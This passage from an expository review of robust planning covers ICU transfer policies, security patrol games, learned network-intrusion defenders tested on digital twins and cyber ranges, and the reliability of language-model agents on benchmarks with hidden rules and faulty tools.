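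There appear to be no published service data on whether ACAS X has reduced near collisions, and such evidence would take a long time to collect. If ACAS X halves the rate seen with TCAS, researchers would need about 68 near collisions in total, over equal flying time with each system, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Alerts are much more common. Monitoring of TCAS in the United States had recorded more than 100,000 encounters with alerts by 2012, so airline data could confirm a lower alert rate long before a lower risk of near collision.

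### When to move a patient to intensive care

Patients who deteriorate on an ordinary ward and go to intensive care in an emergency tend to do worse than patients admitted there directly. Doctors could move some of them earlier, but intensive-care beds are scarce. *Robustness of Proactive Intensive Care Unit Transfer Policies* (Grand-Clément, Chan, Goyal and Escobar, 2023) models this choice as an MDP for a single patient. The states are levels of a severity score, plus outcomes such as an emergency transfer, recovery or death. At each step, the doctor either leaves the patient on the ward or transfers them to intensive care.

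The researchers estimated the transition probabilities from records of 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in northern California. Their uncertainty set is r-rectangular, with shared factors that link the severity levels. Under fairly general conditions, the nominal and robust policies both transfer every patient above some severity level. The robust policy's threshold is the same or lower, so it transfers at least as many patients.

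Caution therefore leads to more action here, whereas it kept the Mars rover from moving towards its goal. Suppose a patient on the ward has a 10 per cent chance of a crisis, and his chance of survival is 60 per cent if he has one and 98 per cent if he doesn't. Waiting gives him a 94.2 per cent chance of survival overall. If an early transfer gives 94 per cent, the nominal planner waits. If the uncertainty set allows a 15 per cent chance of a crisis, the worst-case value of waiting falls to 92.3 per cent. The robust planner then transfers him, because uncertainty about the ward doesn't lower the value of a transfer.

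The model covers only one patient, so the researchers also tested the policies in a simulated hospital, where patients arrive over time and compete for a limited number of intensive-care beds. Small changes in the estimated probabilities markedly affected mortality, length of stay and bed occupancy. This supports the concern about relying on a single best guess of those probabilities. But the robust policy's worst-case guarantee doesn't extend to the whole hospital, because it applies to one patient's outcome, and giving that patient a bed may leave none for a sicker patient who needs it an hour later.

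No real hospital appears to have used either transfer policy. Kaiser Permanente did introduce a related alarm system, in which nurses monitored risk scores remotely and contacted a hospital's rapid-response team about patients in danger. Escobar and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020 that patients who reached the alarm threshold had a 16 per cent lower risk of dying within 30 days where the system was operating. This is evidence that predicting deterioration and responding to it can help, but not that the robust transfer policy works, because the alarm did not use a worst-case planner.

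### Patrols against human opponents

Security agencies face opponents who can watch their patrols and adapt. Researchers often model this as a leader–follower (Stackelberg) game, in which the defender commits to a random patrol schedule and the attacker studies it before choosing a target. Many of these games have no sequence of states, which makes them smaller than a gridworld.

Suppose one boat can guard either a ferry terminal or a fuel dock, and an attack on a guarded target fails. The defender loses 10 if an attack on the terminal succeeds and 4 if an attack on the dock succeeds, while the attacker gains 4 and 8 respectively. A perfectly rational attacker prefers the dock if the boat spends more than a third of its time at the terminal. The defender's best schedule against this attacker keeps the boat at the terminal just over a third of the time.

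| Time at the terminal | Average loss if he attacks the terminal | Average loss if he attacks the dock |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 33% (best against a rational attacker) | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| 71% (maximin) | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The maximin schedule guarantees an average loss of at most 2.9, whatever the attacker wants. The other schedule does better only if he usually makes the choice that the model predicts, and it does worse if he attacks the terminal more than about 29 per cent of the time.

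In 2010, Pita and colleagues tested several defence strategies on 218 people, who played attackers in games based on security at Los Angeles airport. The best strategy, COBRA, allowed for attackers who choose a nearly optimal target and who misjudge how often each target has a guard. It outperformed both the schedule for a perfectly rational attacker and plain maximin, so limited protection against plausible mistakes was more useful in these games than protection against every possible choice.

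Later experiments compared robust methods with statistical models of human behaviour. One such model, quantal response, assumes that people are more likely to choose better targets but don't always choose the best one. A defence based on it beat COBRA in 2011, and in 2012 Pita and colleagues beat that defence with a new robust method, MATCH. In 2013, Nguyen and colleagues had 547 people play more than 11,000 games, in which an improved behavioural model beat MATCH. The ranking changed with the quality of the behavioural model, so these results don't show whether robust planning is better in general.

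The US Coast Guard began using PROTECT, a system that schedules harbour patrols, in Boston in 2011. It models attackers with quantal response and maximises the defender's expected result, so it isn't a maximin planner. Its evaluation found that patrols were less predictable after its introduction than before. A Coast Guard team that took the attackers' point of view also judged the patrols a more effective deterrent. This suggests that PROTECT made patrols harder to exploit. But there were no attacks to count, and the comparison with earlier patrols can't separate the effect of the behavioural model from the effect of added randomness.

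Anti-poaching patrols provide more outcomes to measure, because rangers find snares, camps and carcasses. PAWS, a patrol planner tested in Uganda and Malaysia, originally planned routes from square to square on a grid. In Malaysia, rangers couldn't follow some of the routes because the grid ignored hills and water. *Deploying PAWS* (Fang et al., 2016) describes a rebuilt planner that used ridges, streams and other paths people could walk. An uncertainty set over the number of animals in each square would not have prevented this failure, because every model in the set would have allowed the same impossible routes.

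In later field tests in Uganda and Cambodia, rangers found more signs of poaching in areas that a prediction model had marked high-risk than in areas marked low-risk. This is good evidence that the predictions held in the real parks. The researchers had also developed patrol plans that account for uncertainty in the predictions, but the field tests didn't compare these plans with plans that ignore it. In a fair test, rangers would follow both kinds of plan in similar areas, with equal effort, and count what they found.

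## Computer networks and language-model agents

The defender of a computer network, like a harbour patrol, faces an opponent who can watch and adapt. Networks are easier to study than harbours because researchers can copy them. A copy runs real web servers, databases and intrusion detectors, so researchers can make a plan with a very small model and test it on something much closer to a real system without putting a business at risk.

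### A three-state game for a 31-device network

Hammar (2024), in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, a doctoral thesis from KTH in Stockholm, follows a loop of four steps:

1. Build a digital twin of the target network. Software containers stand in for its 31 devices, and scripted clients use their services.
2. Run the twin with and without attacks, record what the defender would see, and fit a small model to the recordings.
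3. Use the model to compute a defence against an attacker who adapts to it.
4. Run that defence on the twin.

One chapter of Kim Hammar's doctoral thesis is based on *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023), which he wrote with his supervisor, Rolf Stadler. The paper's model has only three states: no intrusion, intrusion, and game over. Every 30 seconds, the defender either waits or uses the next of seven responses, which run from revoking user certificates to blocking all incoming traffic. The attacker decides when to start and stop the intrusion.

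The defender sees only how many alerts an intrusion detector has raised, and uses that number to update its belief about whether an intrusion is under way. Hammar and Stadler recorded alerts on the twin for 23,000 steps, about eight days of running time, then fitted one distribution of alert counts for normal operation and another for intrusions.

The defence then solves

V(b, l) = max over π_D of min over π_A of E[ r + γV(b′, l − a) ].

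Here b is the defender's belief that an intrusion is under way, l is the number of responses left, and a is 1 if the defender uses a response and 0 if it waits. π_D and π_A are the defender's and attacker's strategies. The equation has the same form as the robust Bellman equation, but the minimum is over attacker strategies instead of transition models. The attacker knows the defender's belief.

If higher alert counts are always stronger evidence of an intrusion, the defender's best reply to any attacker is to use its next response once its belief that an intrusion is under way reaches a threshold. The threshold never falls as the responses run out, so the defender needs at least as much suspicion to cut off the whole network as to revoke certificates. Such a reply consists of seven thresholds, one for each response.

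An algorithm called fictitious self-play finds the equilibrium. In each round, both sides learn a good reply to the mixture of strategies the other has used so far, then add that reply to their own mixture. Exploitability is the total that the two sides could gain by each switching to its best reply, and it is zero at an equilibrium. The researchers estimate it with learned replies, which may be weaker than the best replies, so the true value may be higher. Tests with any learned adversary have the same problem when the adversary misses the best attack.

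### The same defence in the simulator and on the twin

| | Simulator | Digital twin |
|---|---|---|
| Test episodes after each of 500 rounds | 500 | 5 |
| Time per training run | About 5 hours | About 12 more hours, for testing only |
| Exploitability | Falls to small values | Falls to small values |
| Defender's reward | Improves during training | Almost the same as in the simulator |

Hammar publishes the last two results as curves from four training runs, without a table of values. The twin's curves depend on few episodes, so a modest difference could be missed. The timing is also puzzling, because each run includes 2,500 episodes on the twin, which would take almost 21 hours in sequence even at one 30-second step per episode. Several copies may have run in parallel.

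The agreement is still informative because ignoring some of the twin's details in the simulator could have ruined the defence, but apparently didn't. The simulator's alert count depends only on whether an intrusion is under way, while the twin's also depends on what the clients and the attacker are doing.

The thesis compares the equilibrium defence with two fixed rules, one that responds to any alert and one based on Snort, a widely used intrusion detector. Both rules did worse as the attacker learned. On the twin, the equilibrium defence blocked the most attacker traffic and only slightly more legitimate traffic than the Snort rule. But the comparison omits a nominal planner, one optimised against a single fixed attacker, although an earlier chapter develops such defences. The results therefore can't separate the benefit of planning for the worst case from the benefit of planning at all.

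The worst case here covers only the attacker's timing. During an intrusion, the attacker in the twin picks its actions at random from a fixed list, and the defender treats the fitted alert distributions as exact. Suppose the defender believes there is a 10 per cent chance of an intrusion, and a low alert count in the model is half as likely during an intrusion as in normal operation. Four low counts in a row reduce the belief to 0.7 per cent. If a stealthier attacker produces low counts as often as normal traffic does, the belief should have stayed at 10 per cent. The equilibrium offers no guarantee against this attacker, because changing the timing of the modelled attack cannot reproduce its behaviour.

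In a later chapter, on online learning, the players revise their conjectures about the model as they play, instead of relying on a wider uncertainty set. The chapter uses the Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which each player's beliefs fit the observations as well as its candidate models allow, even if all those models are wrong. A defender that learns this way can correct a mistaken alert distribution only as far as its candidate models permit, and it may suffer losses before it has seen enough data.

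Hammar did not run the defence on the target network, for safety reasons. He argues that the close match between the simulator and the twin gives confidence in how the defence would perform there. But he fitted the simulator to the same twin he later used for testing, so the match shows that the simulator describes the twin well enough, without showing whether the twin describes the target network. Unlike a production network, the twin had scripted clients and a fixed list of attacks.

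### Learned defenders on 37 virtual machines

A larger test used defenders that learned in a simulator without a worst-case objective. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) ran them on a copy of an office network built by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. An automated attacker had two hours to take over machines. The defender could isolate a machine from the rest of the network or switch it off. On some runs, simulated staff exchanged emails and opened files.

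Each step added a penalty for every machine the attacker had captured and for every machine the defender had isolated or switched off. The table gives the average total penalty. The narrow attack headed for one server, and the broad one explored more of the network.

| Defender | Broad attack, no staff | Broad attack, staff | Narrow attack, no staff | Narrow attack, staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 11,020 | 10,875 | 2,904 | 2,883 |
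| Fixed rule that acts on every alert | 11,586 | 12,157 | 4,721 | 9,525 |
| Learned policy | 12,422 | 14,270 | 6,307 | 13,205 |
| Learned policy, trained with noise | 7,779 | 8,597 | 3,214 | 5,812 |
| Human operators | – | 2,875 | – | 2,956 |

Doing nothing beat every automated defender against the narrow attack. With staff present, the first learned policy halved the losses from the attack itself, from 2,883 to 1,435. But it added another 11,770 in losses by isolating machines or switching them off, largely because ordinary office work set off false alerts. Five people experienced in reading security logs were far better at ignoring these alerts.

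The first policy trained in a simulator with no false alerts. On the real software, each kind of attack step had a 3.3 per cent chance of a false alert per time step when staff were present. The second policy trained with a 1 per cent rate of false and missed alerts, and its costs were 37 to 56 per cent lower than the first policy's in all four conditions. Adding a realistic kind of noise to the simulator helped even though the rate was too low.

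The three active defenders ranked in the same order in every condition, which is encouraging for predictions about ranking. How they compared with doing nothing was less consistent. Against the broad attack, the noise-trained policy did better on average than doing nothing, but its results varied widely. If the 134 episodes were spread evenly, each automated defender had about eight per condition, and a difference as large as the one between the two averages, 8,597 and 10,875, would arise by chance about one time in five.

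Nyberg and colleagues don't report the policies' scores in the simulator, so the drop in performance after transfer is unknown. The study does show why a do-nothing baseline is useful. For several rounds, a fault left the attacker almost harmless, and the researchers credited the defenders with stopping the attacker. They discovered the fault only when they saw that doing nothing also worked very well.

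### Virtualisation and task modelling

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 25 specialists. It uses "sim-to-real gap" broadly for the differences between the training environment and the real system, and divides the gap into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated and real networks, including their users and attackers. The modelling gap comes from turning network defence into a decision problem, with a list of observations, a list of actions, time steps and a reward. Training on a production network would remove only the virtualisation gap.

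The Swedish trial had problems of nearly every kind:

| Part of the gap | What differs | What happened in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Virtualisation: machines | How real software behaves | Some commands failed because a queue was full |
| Virtualisation: people | How users and attackers behave | Simulated staff switched machines back on after the defender had switched them off |
| Modelling: observations | What the defender can see | The attacker's first machine had no monitoring software, by mistake |
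| Modelling: actions | What a command really does | An early version of the isolation command also cut off the machine's alerts |
| Modelling: time steps | When events reach the defender | Alerts about a machine sometimes arrived after it had been switched off |
| Modelling: reward | What the score counts | The score reduced complex operational needs to one number |

The researchers fixed some of these problems before the final runs, but the missing monitoring software went unnoticed throughout. A defender could stop the attacker completely in the simulator, but on the virtual machines the attacker always kept its first foothold, a machine the defender could neither see nor switch off. An uncertainty set over the probabilities of known events would not have included this possibility.

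Hammar tested the move from the twin to a three-state game, which is mostly a modelling step, and his results suggest that it did little harm. The step from the twin to the target network, the virtualisation gap, remains untested.

### Moving between simulators, and training without one

A policy that fails when moved from one simulator to another is unlikely to do well on a real network. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) measured transfer between simulators with simulated attackers, which organisations use to test their defences. They trained the attackers' policies in one simulator and ran them in another without retraining.

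| Method | Success where trained | Success in the second simulator | Transfer drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs and actions matched by position | 21.7% | 13.5% | 8.2 points |
| Hand-built common format | 99.1% | 47.4% | 51.7 points |
| Common format plus a learned, aligned representation | 60.5% | 45.2% | 15.3 points |

Saika and colleagues emphasise that alignment reduced the transfer drop, the fall in score from the first simulator to the second, by 70 per cent. The drop shrank because alignment lowered the score in the first simulator, while the score in the second stayed about the same. The method with the smallest drop performed worst in the second simulator. Random actions succeeded there 0.2 per cent of the time.

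A third simulator, which differed more from the first, gave the opposite result for the two better methods. The aligned policy succeeded in all 20 episodes, while the policy with only the common format succeeded in none. These policies were learned without a worst-case objective. On emulated machines, the transferred policies chose actions similar to those of policies trained for that setting, but the study leaves full emulation results to future work.

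There is less evidence about how often policies succeed after moving from a simulator to an emulator. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) cites the original report on CybORG, a simulator with a matching emulator, as finding that policies trained in the simulator had a success rate of only 66 per cent on the emulator. *FOE-Dreamer* doesn't give their success rate in the simulator, so the figure doesn't show whether performance fell, or by how much.

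One approach is to skip the separate simulator and train the defender on an emulated network of eight machines. Each episode lasts about eight minutes, so three days of training would allow only about 500 episodes if they ran one after another. The defender therefore uses its limited experience to learn a model of the network and practises mostly inside that model. It also learns to distinguish two scripted attackers, one that withdraws at the first sign of a trap and one that may carry on if the target looks valuable.

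After three days, the method's losses were about half those of two standard learning methods with the same computing budget. The method is closer to nominal planning than to worst-case planning, because the defender plans as if its current model were correct. Du and Kiekintveld state that their "operational network" isn't a production network and has no real attackers or users. They also exclude attackers that learn from the defence, the kind of opponent for which the stopping game was designed.

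### Why software tasks have hidden state

A language-model agent reads text, chooses an action such as a database query or a click, and reads the result. Its actions can make lasting changes, such as cancelling an order or deleting a file, so the same command can have a different effect the second time. The agent also sees only a small part of the system. A web page shows some fields of a record but not the rules that govern it, and another user may change the record a moment later.

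Suppose an agent asks a payment service to refund a customer, the request times out, and the agent can't tell from the screen whether the refund went through. Trying again risks a duplicate payment, which carries a penalty of 100 points, while checking the ledger first loses 5 points. If the agent's best estimate is a 2 per cent chance that the refund went through, the expected loss from trying again is 2 points, so a nominal planner tries again. If the uncertainty set includes probabilities up to 10 per cent, the worst-case expected loss is 10 points, so a worst-case planner checks the ledger.

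Language models can reach the same decision by reasoning in words, but the agents in the following tests don't calculate a worst-case value over a stated set of models. Their success or failure under disturbance therefore isn't evidence for or against worst-case planning.

### A grid puzzle with undisclosed rules

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, put many of the difficulties of deployment into a small grid game. The agent must collect three keys and leave through a door within a limited number of steps, such as 200. It sees a 5 by 5 window around itself, and the game makes the task harder in several ways:

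- Some tiles follow undisclosed rules. Touching one may produce a key, a hazard or nothing, depending partly on how much energy the agent has left.
- Information has a price. The agent can spend energy to see farther or to reveal hidden tiles.
- Up to 20 per cent of the tiles it sees may be wrong, and up to 10 per cent of its moves fail.
- Conditions change every 25 steps, and the agent jumps to another place every 50 steps.
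- Every 100 steps, the agent's own abilities drift. For example, its moves may start to fail more often.

The researchers tested five models, each in 50 games per grid size, with all the difficulties switched on.

| Model | 6 by 6 | 8 by 8 | 10 by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
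| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Newer models have since appeared, so the success rates are weak evidence of how current agents perform. It still matters, though, whether results on one grid predict results on another. Gemini 3 Pro came first on the smallest and largest grids but third on the middle one. GPT-5.2 fell from second place on the middle grid to fourth on the largest. Among the four leading models, the rank correlation between the middle and largest grids is 0.

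Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conclude that rankings are unstable because different strategies suit different conditions, but chance could explain much of the instability. If four equally good models each played 50 games, the best would typically score about 14 points higher than the worst. The actual differences between the best and worst of the leading four were 16, 20 and 12 points. The data do show that Qwen3, which ran without a step-by-step reasoning mode, was much worse than the others, and that all five did worse on the largest grid than on the smallest.

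The study also provides little evidence about drift. The four leading models' successful games averaged between 23 and 85 steps, and the first drift came at step 100, so most of these games probably ended before the agent's abilities changed.

Other tests introduced one difficulty at a time. Some models did better with moderate noise than with none, and GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when it jumped to another place every ten steps. The researchers suggest that disruption can help an agent explore. But each result comes from only five games. An agent with an even chance of winning each game has a 38 per cent chance of winning at most one or at least four out of five, so variation of this size is to be expected by chance.

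The action records show differences between models that a single success rate does not show. GPT-5 mini spent more on information early on than the other leading models. It finished its successful games in the fewest steps on every grid, although it never had the highest success rate. Qwen3 rarely spent anything on information and used up much of its energy touching tiles whose effects it didn't know. These differences would matter to anyone paying for each database query or worried about damage during a task.

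The puzzle is difficult, but it is still a gridworld, and the study doesn't compare the models' results on it with their performance on real software. The study can show that an agent copes badly with hidden rules and noise in a game, but not whether the best player would also be the best at a task such as issuing refunds.

### Repeated success and faulty tools

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka describe several tests on realistic software that come closer to that question. τ-bench and ToolSandbox give agents a simulated user and tools whose effects persist. *Tools Fail* studies tools that return wrong results without an error message, and *Hell or High Water* tests whether an agent can find another way when an outside service fails.

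An average success rate isn't enough for such tasks, because a business needs the same request to work every time. A stricter measure is the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in every one of k attempts. If its chance of success on task i is pᵢ and the attempts are independent, the expected share is the average of pᵢᵏ over all tasks. Three agents with the same average can have very different results:

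| Agent's chance of success | Average success | Tasks completed in all eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the rest | 90% | 58% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the rest | 90% | 90% |

The third agent is the easiest to deploy safely if its owner can identify the tasks it always fails, because a person can handle those. But eight successes under the same conditions don't establish worst-case performance. The first agent might fail every time a particular tool returns stale data, and the tests wouldn't reveal this if the tool always returned current data during testing.

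To add a worst-case planner to such an agent, engineers would have to specify the uncertainty set. For the refund, the set could contain every plausible probability that a request went through before the timeout. Engineers could estimate that range from logs and test the planner by making the payment service fail on purpose.
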